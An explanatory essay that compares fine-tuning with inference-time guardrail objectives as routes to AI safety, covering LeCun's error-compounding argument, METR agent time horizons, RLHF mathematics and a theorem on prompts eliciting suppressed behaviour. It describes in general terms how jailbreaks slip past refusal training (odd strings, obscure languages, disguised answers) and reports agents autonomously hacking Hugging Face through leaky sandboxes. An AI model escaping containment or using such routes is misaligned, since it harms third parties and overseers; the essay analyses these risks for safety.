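# Explicit objectives at inference time and fine-tuning as ways to make AI systems safe

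## Two proposals for making AI systems safe

AI developers have two broad ways to keep a system from doing harm. They can train it until it rarely misbehaves, or they can build it to score each possible action against explicit goals and limits before it acts. Today's chatbot makers rely mostly on training. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn from text and produce text. Their makers adjust these models by *fine-tuning*, which means further training an existing model's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to change its behaviour.

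Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is the best-known advocate of building safety in as an explicit objective. He argues that fine-tuning can only patch a language model and will never make it controllable. He wants systems that choose each action by minimising objectives, including safety rules, while they run.

### How a language model produces an answer

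A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "Put the kettle", for instance, a model might give "on" a probability of 0.8, "down" 0.05, and tens of thousands of other tokens tiny probabilities. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. Researchers call such models *autoregressive* because each output becomes part of the next input.

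If x is the user's prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The model assigns a probability to every complete answer, but the loop never compares one complete answer with another. It also never removes a token that turned out badly, though the model can write "that was wrong" later in the text.

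In an interview, Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, LeCun calls this kind of architecture "input-output based". According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, he also complained that language models use a fixed amount of computation on every response, however hard the question. The amount is roughly fixed for each token, but not for a whole response. Developers now train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, sometimes pages of them, so that they use more computation on harder questions.

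The probabilities come from training, which most developers do in three stages. They begin with *pretraining*, in which they adjust the weights so that the model gives high probability to the token that comes next in an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) put the training set of a language model at about ten trillion tokens, which a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish. A pretrained model is good at continuing text of any kind, whether a recipe or a threatening letter.

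The next step is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which experts write good answers to sample requests and the developers train the model further on these requests and answers. The model is still predicting the next token, but now every text it learns from shows an assistant doing its job, sometimes by declining a dangerous request.

The developers then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between LeCun and a senior Google executive, summarises the method: the model produces many outputs, people rate them, and training adjusts the parameters to favour the good ones. In the common version, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high predicted ratings, while penalising it for departing too far from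 the *reference model*, the version from before this stage. When raters give harmful answers low ratings, training makes the model less likely to produce such answers.

The raters play no part after training ends, and in the standard arrangement neither does the reward model. Users receive one set of weights and the same token loop as before. The developers' wishes affect the output only through the probabilities that training changed. A harmful answer that was once likely may now be extremely unlikely, but in the plain version of the loop its probability stays above zero.

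### Searching for an answer

Engineers use the word *inference* for running a model after its training is over. *Inference-time optimisation* means searching for the output or action that scores best on an objective while the system runs, with its weights fixed. In symbols, the system looks for

a* = argmin over a of C(s, a)

where s is the current situation, a is a candidate action or answer, and C is a cost that the designers want to be low. Such a system needs a component that scores a candidate and another that hunts for better candidates. LeCun traces the idea to the 1950s, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program they named the General Problem Solver. Newell and Simon had not realised, he tells Manyika, that most interesting search problems are intractable. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the difficulty grows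 exponentially as the number of cities rises. Practical systems therefore often settle for a good candidate and never learn whether it was the best. For safety this matters more than it may seem, since a promise about the lowest-cost plan covers only systems that find it.

Designers of chess and Go programs limit how many moves the program has to search. A neural network proposes a few promising moves, a second component evaluates the positions they lead to, and the program discards the rest of the game tree.

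LeCun proposes that machines acting in the physical world search with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and a proposed action. A *planner*, the part of the system that chooses actions, can use these predictions to compute the total cost of a sequence of actions. For example, when a robot arm has to carry a hot pan to a table, the task cost falls as the predicted position of the pan nears the table, while a second cost rises steeply whenever the predicted path passes close to a person. LeCun calls terms of this second kind guardrail objectives, and in the Harvard lecture he described them as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". If all goes well, the search rejects the dangerous path before the arm moves.

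Parts of this proposal already exist. The Language Log blog post *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the abstract of a June 2025 paper on V-JEPA 2, a world model that follows LeCun's approach. The researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on under 62 hours of robot video. They used it to plan for robot arms in two laboratories, without collecting any training data from the robots there. The arms picked up and placed objects to match an image of the goal. The abstract does not mention a guardrail term. The results are evidence that planning with a learned world model can work on simple tasks, but they do not address safety.

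Producing an output and searching for one are different methods, but a single product can use both. LeCun says "There's no search in a pure LLM," but he acknowledges in the same conversation that some systems have a language model write many candidate sequences and a separate network pick the best. He calls this "a very primitive form" of search and would rather search over abstract representations than over words.

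RLHF also blurs the distinction between the two proposals, because it optimises an explicit score. Developers optimise that score during training, on average over a large collection of prompts, and hope that the resulting behaviour carries over to new users. A system that searches at inference instead applies its score to each request or situation it faces. This appeals to anyone worried about rare cases, but it also means that an error in the score directly affects every decision.

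### Who claims what

In February 2025, at the AI, Science and Society event in Paris, LeCun listed requirements for future systems, including that they be "controllable and safe by design not by fine-tuning", according to Language Log's transcript. He added that fine-tuning was "the case for LLMs". He had shown nearly the same words on a slide at Harvard eleven months earlier. There he also wrote that autoregressive language models "are not controllable", basing this on a formula for how small errors accumulate over a long answer.

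People on the other side rarely sum up their position, but it can be inferred from what they do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their language models to refuse harmful requests and then add outside safeguards: filters on inputs and outputs, limits on which tools an agent may use, and isolated computing environments known as sandboxes. They are betting that safety training and these safeguards together can make the failure rate low enough for a given use, even if no single layer is perfect.

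LeCun is now pursuing his proposal at AMI Labs, a Paris-based start-up whose stated aim is to build systems that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". He joined Meta in 2013, left in late 2025, and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs. Observer reported that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, from investors including Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt.

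He does not promise quick results. "It's not going to happen next year," he said at a conference in June 2026. The evidence about the two proposals is therefore very uneven. Language models have a long public record of failures because many people use them and a fair number try to break them. Nobody has yet deployed a general-purpose planner with guardrail objectives, so the absence of reported failures should count for little.

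### What "control" can mean

Much of the argument turns on the word "controllable", which people use for at least three different properties.

One aim is for the system to do the task someone requested. A model that invents a legal citation when a lawyer wants a real one fails at this, even if nobody is harmed. Another aim is for the system to avoid specified harms, such as giving instructions for a weapon or, in the case of a robot, hitting a bystander. A system can achieve either aim without the other. A chatbot that refuses every request avoids giving harmful answers but is useless. An agent that breaks into another company's computers to complete its assignment does the task but causes harm.

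The remaining property is that the system does the task, or avoids the harm, on inputs nobody tested. LeCun presses this point hardest in his conversation with Manyika. Developers fine-tune for common questions, he says, but there is "always a long tail of other questions and prompts" outside the training set, and covering more of it gets steadily more expensive. He is talking mainly about wrong answers, but the worry extends to safety. Some untested inputs are merely unusual, while others are *jailbreaks*, which someone has designed to make a model produce what its safety training was meant to prevent. Good behaviour on odd but innocent questions is weak evidence of good behaviour under attack. A planner faces untested situations too, and has to predict their consequences with a world model that also learned from limited data.

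The distinction helps explain LeCun's comments on the events of 2026. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that such agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", that the sandboxes meant to hold them were "leaky and horribly designed", and that the incidents were "totally preventable".

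On that account, the agents did their task but did not avoid harm. Even the word "asked" is too strong, because Forlini describes the hacking as autonomous, and the request can have covered at most the goal and hardly the means. More strikingly, LeCun blames the sandbox, an outside safeguard of the sort that defenders of language models rely on. If a better sandbox would have prevented the break-in, then a language model inside good containment can avoid at least some serious harms. This does not contradict his view that the model itself is uncontrollable, but it narrows the dispute, because the people who deploy these systems care about the whole arrangement, including containment.

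### Guarantees and failure rates

A *guarantee* is a statement that a property holds for every case covered by stated assumptions. A *measured failure rate* is the share of cases in which a system failed during a test. Even a measured rate of zero is not a guarantee, because the system may still fail in cases the test did not include.

If a developer draws 3,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and the model gives no harmful answers, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a service that handles ten million requests a day could still produce up to 10,000 harmful answers daily. Whether this is low enough depends on the harm, since 10,000 rude replies would be embarrassing but 10,000 usable recipes for a nerve agent would be catastrophic. The figure also holds only while future prompts resemble the tested ones,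 so it doesn't cover attackers, who deliberately search for prompts that produce harmful answers and can reuse and share any they find.

Guarantees avoid this problem but have a different one. Suppose the software around an autoregressive language model sets the probability of every token on a banned list to zero. If the software works as written, the model will never output a banned token, whatever the prompt. This is a real guarantee, but a weak one, because the model can still describe a dangerous procedure without using any token on the list. The engineers want the model to give no dangerous help, but they can prove only that it will output no banned tokens.

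A planner with guardrail objectives needs the same scrutiny. LeCun's word "ensure" implies a guarantee, and some designs can offer one. If the guardrail is a strict limit and the search respects it, the planner will never select a plan that it predicts will cross the limit. This guarantee covers only predicted outcomes. To conclude that the actual outcome will be safe, the designers must also assume that the world model is accurate in the situation at hand and that the guardrail captures the harm they had in mind. If either assumption fails, the robot can injure someone even though the guarantee holds.

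The claim that a system is safe by design therefore needs different support from the claim that its failure rate is low enough. Defenders of fine-tuning need to give a failure rate and a reason to think it will hold up on new inputs and against people trying to raise it. LeCun needs to list his assumptions and give evidence that they hold outside the laboratory. He also needs to support his claim that no amount of training could bring a language model's failure rate down far enough.

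## LeCun's argument that language models cannot be controlled

LeCun gives three reasons why no amount of training would bring the failure rate down far enough. Errors build up as an answer gets longer. Fine-tuning cannot cover every prompt that people will write. And a system that does not predict the consequences of its actions cannot avoid the harmful ones. He often makes these points together, but they rest on different assumptions, and much of the failure he predicts is inaccuracy, which is not necessarily harmful.

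### The error formula

His best-known argument starts from e, the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If e is the same for every token, whatever came before, and the model never repairs a mistake, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, a 100-token answer has a 37 per cent chance of being correct. At 500 tokens, which is less than a page of text, the chance is 0.7 per cent. LeCun gave the formula in social media posts, which are reproduced in a Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. He wrote that training can make e smaller but "cannot eliminate the problem entirely". A viewer of the talk he gave at MIT in July 2023 put his conclusion more bluntly, writing in notes that autoregressive models "can not be fixed to become factual".

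The formula does not explain why a mistake should be permanent. A commenter named Razied offers a reason in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a forum debate from 2023. A model learns to continue text that people wrote, but at inference it continues text that it wrote itself. In Razied's example, a model writing chess commentary says that a player has captured the queen when the queen is still on the board. Chess books don't contain such mistakes, so the model has no examples of how to continue after one. It continues as if the statement were true and begins to describe impossible moves. Researchers who train machines to copy recordings of an expert's actions know the same problem. The expert rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings don't show how to recover from them.

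Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and notes that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and a model that never recovers from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

Take the constant error rate. Some tokens are nearly certain, such as the one after "the United States of", while others decide a date or a step in a proof. If token i has its own error rate eᵢ, and these rates are small, then

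P(correct) ≈ exp(−(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ))

The chance of success therefore depends on the running total of the error rates. It still decays exponentially if each new stretch of text adds about as much to the total as the last, but it levels off if the total does. Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue for something close to the second case. They say that errors cluster at "key tokens", which make up about 5 to 10 per cent of the text, and that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text does. If that number grows with the logarithm of the text's length, for example, the chance of success falls as a power of the length, which is much slower than exponential decay. The chance of success would stop falling if the number of key tokens stopped growing.

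Clustering alone does not help, however. If all the risk in the 500-token answer sits in 25 tokens, each with a 20 per cent chance of error, the average error rate is still 1 per cent and the chance of a correct answer is 0.4 per cent, slightly worse than before. The argument depends entirely on the number of key tokens growing slowly as texts get longer, which Arbuzov and colleagues assume but do not measure. They also cite a finding that about 9 per cent of tokens depend on distant context. If that share stays fixed as texts get longer, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, and the chance of a correct answer again falls exponentially.

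The assumption that errors are independent matters more. Suppose a model gets 0.1 per cent of tokens wrong in nine answers out of ten, and 9.1 per cent wrong in the tenth, perhaps because it knows little about the subject. The average error rate is again 1 per cent, but about 55 per cent of its 500-token answers would be correct, because most of the errors fall in a tenth of the answers.

The argument changes most if a model can recover from its errors. Miranda suggests modelling the answer as a process that moves between two states, on track and off track. If the chance of leaving the track at each step is e and the chance of returning is r, in the long run the answer is on track with probability r/(r + e). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.05, that is 83 per cent, however long the answer gets. One participant in the forum debate thought this settled the matter, because models can correct a wrong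 answer after writing it. Another replied that the longer a model writes, the less probable its text becomes as a piece of human writing. The post's author answered that improbable text can still make sense, which seems right, since a novel can make sense even though another novelist would have been very unlikely to write it.

Recovery is easier when something outside the language model detects the mistake. Miranda mentions Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs and can reject a bad step so the language model tries again. He proposes testing whether the recovery model fits real systems better than LeCun's formula, but he reports no results.

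An agent can fix a bad line of code before anyone runs it, but it cannot unsend an email or restore a deleted database that had no backup. The assumption that an agent cannot recover from its mistakes is realistic for actions like these, which matter most for safety.

### Longer tasks and falling error rates

Early evidence supported LeCun. Dziri and colleagues (2023), whom Arbuzov and colleagues cite for the formula, gave language models problems that require many small steps in sequence, such as multiplying long numbers, and accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps grew. Those models had little of the training in writing out long reasoning that newer ones receive, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

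*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, provides a longer record. They gave agents tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and measured how long people took to do the same tasks. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. They found that this horizon had been doubling every 207 days. The horizon for 80 per cent success was four to six times shorter, so agents that sometimes managed hard tasks could not reliably do moderate ones.

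The researchers also read a sample of 63 failed runs. An older GPT-4 agent tended to repeat an action that had not worked, while the newer agent was markedly better at adapting. The sample is small, but it suggests that the chance of recovering from a failed action had gone up.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple model fits METR's data. It gives an agent a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. If T is the agent's 50 per cent horizon, its chance of completing a task of human length t is

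P(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

Ord's model has the same form as LeCun's formula, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of finishing two days' work. The model predicts that an agent's 80 per cent horizon will be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR measured an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considers within the margin of error. He took the model's fit to the data as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

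LeCun's formula and METR's steep growth could both be right because they describe different things. The formula compares short and long tasks for one model with a fixed error rate e, while METR's trend compares successive models, whose e keeps falling. For small e, the length at which success falls to 50 per cent is about 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles that length.

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens | Length with a 50% chance of success |
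|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0 | 69 tokens |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% | 693 tokens |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 61% | 6,931 tokens |

Every row decays exponentially with length, though each is far better than the one above. In Razied's version of the argument, halving the error rate "merely doubles" the length of coherent text, but repeated doublings produce a large increase. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, and METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more; METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. That is about four doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in little more than a year.

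Agents on tasks of this length write far more than 500 tokens. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, its rate of uncorrected, fatal errors can be only about 0.0007 per cent per token. An e of 1 per cent, which may once have been a reasonable illustration, no longer describes these systems.

Nobody knows how long the improvement will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that estimates the growth at about tenfold a year, raises the possibility that the pace of 2024 and 2025 was exceptional and that the older seven-month doubling will return. LeCun's argument would look much stronger if error rates stopped falling. But the formula gives no reason to expect that, because it takes e as given.

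Safety usually calls for much more than 50 per cent reliability, and here the forecasts are shaky. Under Ord's constant-failure model, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would have a 99 per cent horizon of about 14 minutes. Ord has since changed his mind about the model. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, adopted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve:

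P(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale, and k describes how the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. A k of 1 gives the constant risk of the earlier model, and a k below 1 means that the risk per minute declines. Hamilton's estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for people is 0.37. Compared with a constant risk, a declining risk makes success more likely on very long tasks but makes high reliability harder to reach on short ones. With k = 0.6, the 16-hour agent's 99 per cent horizon would be about 50 seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 per cent horizon roughly twenty times longer, so Ord concludes that these figures are deeply uncertain.

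Other data are closer to LeCun's formula. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs in which agents attempted the same kind of task at different lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, exponential decay fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop. In the other eight, the shape was a threshold or a cliff, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model. None of the three shapes includes recovery, so the comparison does not show whether one that did would have fitted even better.

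Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, raises a deeper problem with inferring any mechanism from METR's curves. Suppose that an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks. It might have a 50% chance on each task, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the others. The success curve is the same in both cases, but repeated attempts at the same task would show the difference, because two runs will both succeed a quarter of the time in the first case and half the time in the second. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also make the risk of failure appear to decline during a task even if it doesn't. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao finds evidence against a steady or declining risk for five frontier models, though only under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In METR's updated data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

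Zhao also cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who found that in 83 per cent of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 per cent. Runs launched together can fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a fault in shared infrastructure, which would inflate the 83 per cent figure. Even so, the count suggests that failure depends heavily on which task the agent gets, and less on a chance error in a single token. This counts against the compounding argument but fits well with LeCun's worry about unfamiliar prompts.

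These measurements all track task completion, so they are evidence about accuracy. A wrong answer is usually harmless, and METR's tests count a refusal as a failure even when refusing is the safe thing to do. Applying the formula to safety requires replacing e with h, the probability that a token or an action causes harm, and no horizon curve measures h. As e falls, h can even rise, because a model that makes fewer mistakes over a long task is also better at finishing a long cyberattack.

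### The long tail of prompts

LeCun thinks requests are too varied for developers to show a model every kind during training, which would otherwise make some random error tolerable. Because people tend to ask similar things, he told Fridman, fine-tuning can cover "80% or whatever" of their questions. The rest include an enormous number of rare prompts, and the model can fail on any of them. For example, he said, a model can give a completely different answer if someone adds an essentially random string of characters to a prompt, or replaces a few words of an English question with the same words in another language.

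In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that a system can seem "amazingly smart" to a user and then turn out to lack some basic notion, because its makers never trained it on that version of the question. They contrasted such a system with one that has a world model, which it could use to plan in a situation it has never faced.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so no training set will ever contain more than a tiny share of them. But the same is true of nearly everything that machines learn. A spam filter has seen hardly any of the emails that someone could write, yet it catches most spam because new spam resembles old spam. LeCun allows for this when he says that a model behaves properly on its training prompts "or things that are similar". His argument therefore depends on how much a prompt can differ from the training prompts before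 the model misbehaves, and we cannot work that out from the number of possible prompts.

LeCun goes too far when he says the model ends up as "a giant lookup table essentially". A lookup table can answer only the questions someone has put in it. An agent working on one of METR's longer tasks has to respond to files and error messages that its own earlier steps produced, and nobody could have listed those in advance. Fridman more usefully asked him what fraction of the prompts people are likely to write would break the system. LeCun answered with the same rough 80 per cent, but gave no estimate of how often models fail on the rest.

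Most of this argument is also about accuracy. LeCun predicts that a model will produce "complete nonsense" on unfamiliar prompts, but nonsense in a chat window is fairly safe, since someone who asks for a nerve agent recipe and receives gibberish is no more dangerous than before. The risk comes from prompts on which the model stays competent but its safety training fails. Such prompts can exist because pretraining is much broader than fine-tuning. A model may have learned to read an obscure language or a simple code from ordinary web text, while its developers wrote nearly all their refusal examples in a few major languages. A harmful request in the obscure language could then get a fluent and useful reply.

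So the safety version of the long-tail argument needs the model to generalise well in one respect and badly in another, unlike a lookup table that runs out of entries. This version is stronger, because measured jailbreaks show that prompts with this effect exist, and attackers can use them however rare they are in ordinary use. LeCun's example of the random string is a jailbreak of this sort.

Developers can use a separate filter to check the model's answers instead of trying to cover every prompt. The filter has a narrower task than the model because many prompts can lead to the same few kinds of dangerous answer. But the filter is usually a trained network too, with its own long tail of cases that training didn't cover, especially if the user can persuade the model to disguise its answer.

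### Predicting consequences

LeCun's remaining argument is about safety. In a talk on 1 April 2026, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he complained that everyone in AI was discussing agents although almost none of these systems could predict the outcome of their actions. He said that choosing actions without predicting their outcomes was a very bad method and that "it might be dangerous". The podcast Unsupervised Learning puts his view more strongly in its description of the episode *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), writing that he believes language models are "intrinsically unsafe" and can't predict the consequences of their actions.

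A machine can avoid some harms without predicting anything. A microwave oven stops when someone opens the door because engineers foresaw the danger and fitted a switch. Refusal training is similar, since developers decide in advance which requests are dangerous and train the model to refuse them. This approach fails when the harm depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Suppose an agent has to free up space on a computer. A rule against deleting files would make the task impossible, so before deleting a folder the agent has to work out whether it holds the only copy of someone's thesis. LeCun is right that avoiding such harm takes some prediction.

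It is not clear that language models are unable to predict the consequences of their actions. An engineer can instruct a model to write down what a command will do, and what could go wrong, before issuing it. LeCun concedes part of this. When Fridman asked about one of LeCun's own examples of planning, a trip from New York to Paris, LeCun agreed that a language model could plan it if someone fine-tuned the model for the task, "down to a certain level where things can be formulated in terms of words". He said it could not plan in words how to climb down stairs or get up from a chair.

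The concession applies to much of what today's agents do. They mostly work with commands, code and messages, and many of the consequences also take the form of text, such as a missing file or an angry reply. His objection is much stronger for robots, where a safe movement and a dangerous one may differ by a few centimetres that no sentence would capture.

Asking a model to predict an action's consequences has limits even in software. The forecast may be wrong, and in the plain token loop it is just more text that changes the probabilities of later tokens. A model could write "this will erase the backups" and then issue the command anyway. Training can make that very rare, but nothing in the loop rules it out. To make the action depend on the forecast, engineers can put a *predictive guardrail* around the agent, which predicts the consequences of a proposed action before allowing it. LeCun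 would probably say that the result is no longer a pure language model, as he does of systems that generate several candidates and pick the best. By that definition his claim may well be true, but it applies to a bare model, which companies seldom deploy without other safeguards.

Prediction is also not enough for safety. The agents that broke into Hugging Face almost certainly needed some ability to predict what their commands would do, and better prediction might have made them more effective attackers. To prevent the break-in, a system would also have needed an objective or a rule that made the predicted intrusion a reason not to act.

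### What "uncontrollable" would have to mean

LeCun is right that plain token-by-token generation is uncontrollable if the word means that the probability of harm never reaches zero. But by that standard, car brakes are also uncontrollable, and so is any planner whose world model can be wrong. This definition therefore wouldn't distinguish his proposal from the systems he criticises.

LeCun might mean that training cannot lower the failure rate. METR's record is strong evidence against this for accuracy, but only tests of harmful behaviour can show whether it is true for harm. None of his three arguments includes such tests.

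The claim becomes more interesting if it means that the failure rate cannot fall far enough for a particular use. Consider an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing some irreversible harm. Over a year, the probability of at least one such harm is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^365,000 ≈ 31 per cent

This is the most convincing form of the compounding argument because it counts irreversible harms over a year of use rather than wrong tokens. Most companies would accept that risk if the harm were a lost spreadsheet but not if it were a death, so the conclusion depends on how the model is used and on the measured rate of harm, h. It does not follow from the autoregressive design, and a planner that caused harm at the same rate would be no safer.

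The last possibility is that nobody can state a useful limit on the model's behaviour that holds for every input. LeCun's case is strongest on this reading. Developers have no proof that a trained model will refuse every dangerous request, and the long-tail argument explains why testing will not produce one. But a limit can come from outside the model. An agent without the password to a company's database cannot log in and delete it, whatever tokens it produces, as long as the access controls work.

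Access controls do little to prevent harms caused by text. A chatbot has to send text to its users, and no permission setting can distinguish a paragraph that explains how a poison works from one that helps somebody use it.

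## What fine-tuning changes and what it guarantees

When the harm is in the text itself, developers rely heavily on training to make harmful answers unlikely. How unlikely depends on the training objective. The usual RLHF objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate how likely harmful answers would still be after perfect training.

### The training objective and its solution

For a prompt x and an answer y, let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that the reference model gives that answer, π(y|x) the probability under the model in training, and r(x, y) the reward. Developers adjust π to make this quantity as large as possible:

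J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the trained model's answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the trained model always gave a single answer that the reference model gives once in a hundred tries, the divergence would be log 100, or about 4.6 (all logarithms here are natural). The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without that penalty, training would push all the probability onto whichever answer scored highest, even if it scored highest only because of a mistake in the reward model.

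Developers use the same objective when the reward comes from an automatic check, such as one that tests whether a math answer is correct. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the source of the reward as the only difference.

The solution takes a few lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short version of the proof. Start by multiplying the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and dividing by a total Z(x) so that they add up to 1:

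π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting this expression for r into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The best possible model is therefore π*, where π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

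Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution, but *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives a more helpful interpretation here. The reference model supplies the starting beliefs about what the answer should be, and the reward acts as evidence. Training therefore reweights the answers the reference model would have given, making some more likely and others less likely.

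### Why a harmful answer keeps some probability

Multiplying a probability by exp(r/β) gives zero only if the probability was already zero or the reward is minus infinity. So with finite rewards, every answer that the reference model can give keeps some probability. The derivation in *Learning When to Think* (2026), which sets the slope of the objective to zero, shows why. As an answer's probability approaches zero, the slope of the penalty becomes infinitely steep, and at some point removing the remaining probability would increase the penalty more than the reward. A reward of minus infinity would ban the answer completely, though an autoregressive model may be unable to learn such a ban exactly.

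Fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by a fixed factor, but a prompt can raise the odds to which that factor applies. The probability that remains after fine-tuning is therefore not always small enough to ignore.

Suppose there are two answers, one harmful and one safe, and the harmful one earns 5 units less reward. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by e⁻⁵, or about 1/148. On a plain request, the reference model gives the harmful answer 20% of the time, odds of 0.25. Training cuts the odds to 0.0017, so the trained model gives the harmful answer about 0.17% of the time. Now suppose a user words the request so that the reference model gives the harmful answer 99% of the time. Training cuts the odds from 99 to 0.67, so the trained model still gives the harmful answer about 40% of the time.

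| Harmful answer in the reference model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.17% | 0.001% |
| 99% | 40% | 0.45% |
| 99.99% | 98.5% | 31% |

For the 99% prompt with β = 1, reducing the harmful answer's probability from 40% to zero would add 2 units of reward but 2.5 units of penalty, so the optimum stays at 40%. Halving β makes the harmful answer much less likely, but it also lets any errors in the reward move the model further from where it started.

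The example assumes the reward gap is 5 on both prompts, but real gaps may be larger or smaller. If developers find the second prompt and raters penalize the harmful answer more heavily, the gap might grow to 10, and the harmful answer's probability would fall to 0.45%. If the wording hides the harm so well that the reward model scores both answers equally, the gap is zero and training leaves the probability at 99%.

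The formula also describes perfect training on a single prompt. Real training only gets near that optimum, and the mathematics doesn't show how well the result carries over to other prompts.

Changing the training method does not remove the trade-off between reward and divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest reward that any method could reach at each level of divergence, and compares real methods with that limit on a safety dataset and a summarisation dataset. Best-of-N, a simple method that draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to the limit, so a cleverer algorithm could gain little more reward for the same divergence. However, the limit assumes an ideal reward model, which developers do not have.

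### A theorem about prompts

Users choose the prompt, even though they cannot change the reward used in fine-tuning. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, there is always a short prompt that brings out a behaviour that fine-tuning has made less likely.

They give every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. They then describe the model, before anyone prompts it, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

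P(text) = α × P_bad(text) + (1 − α) × P_good(text)

The weight α can be tiny, as long as it is above zero. The bad part has to behave badly whatever the prompt, so that its average score never rises above some negative number γ. The two parts also have to remain distinguishable. For text that the bad part writes, the KL divergence between the parts' predictions of the next sentence must on average stay above a number d. (Wolf and colleagues write β for this number, which would clash with the β in the training objective.) The theorem then guarantees that a prompt of

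n = (1/d) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences can bring the model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero.

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which part of the mixture is writing. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the bad part are

α/(1 − α) × P_bad(s)/P_good(s)

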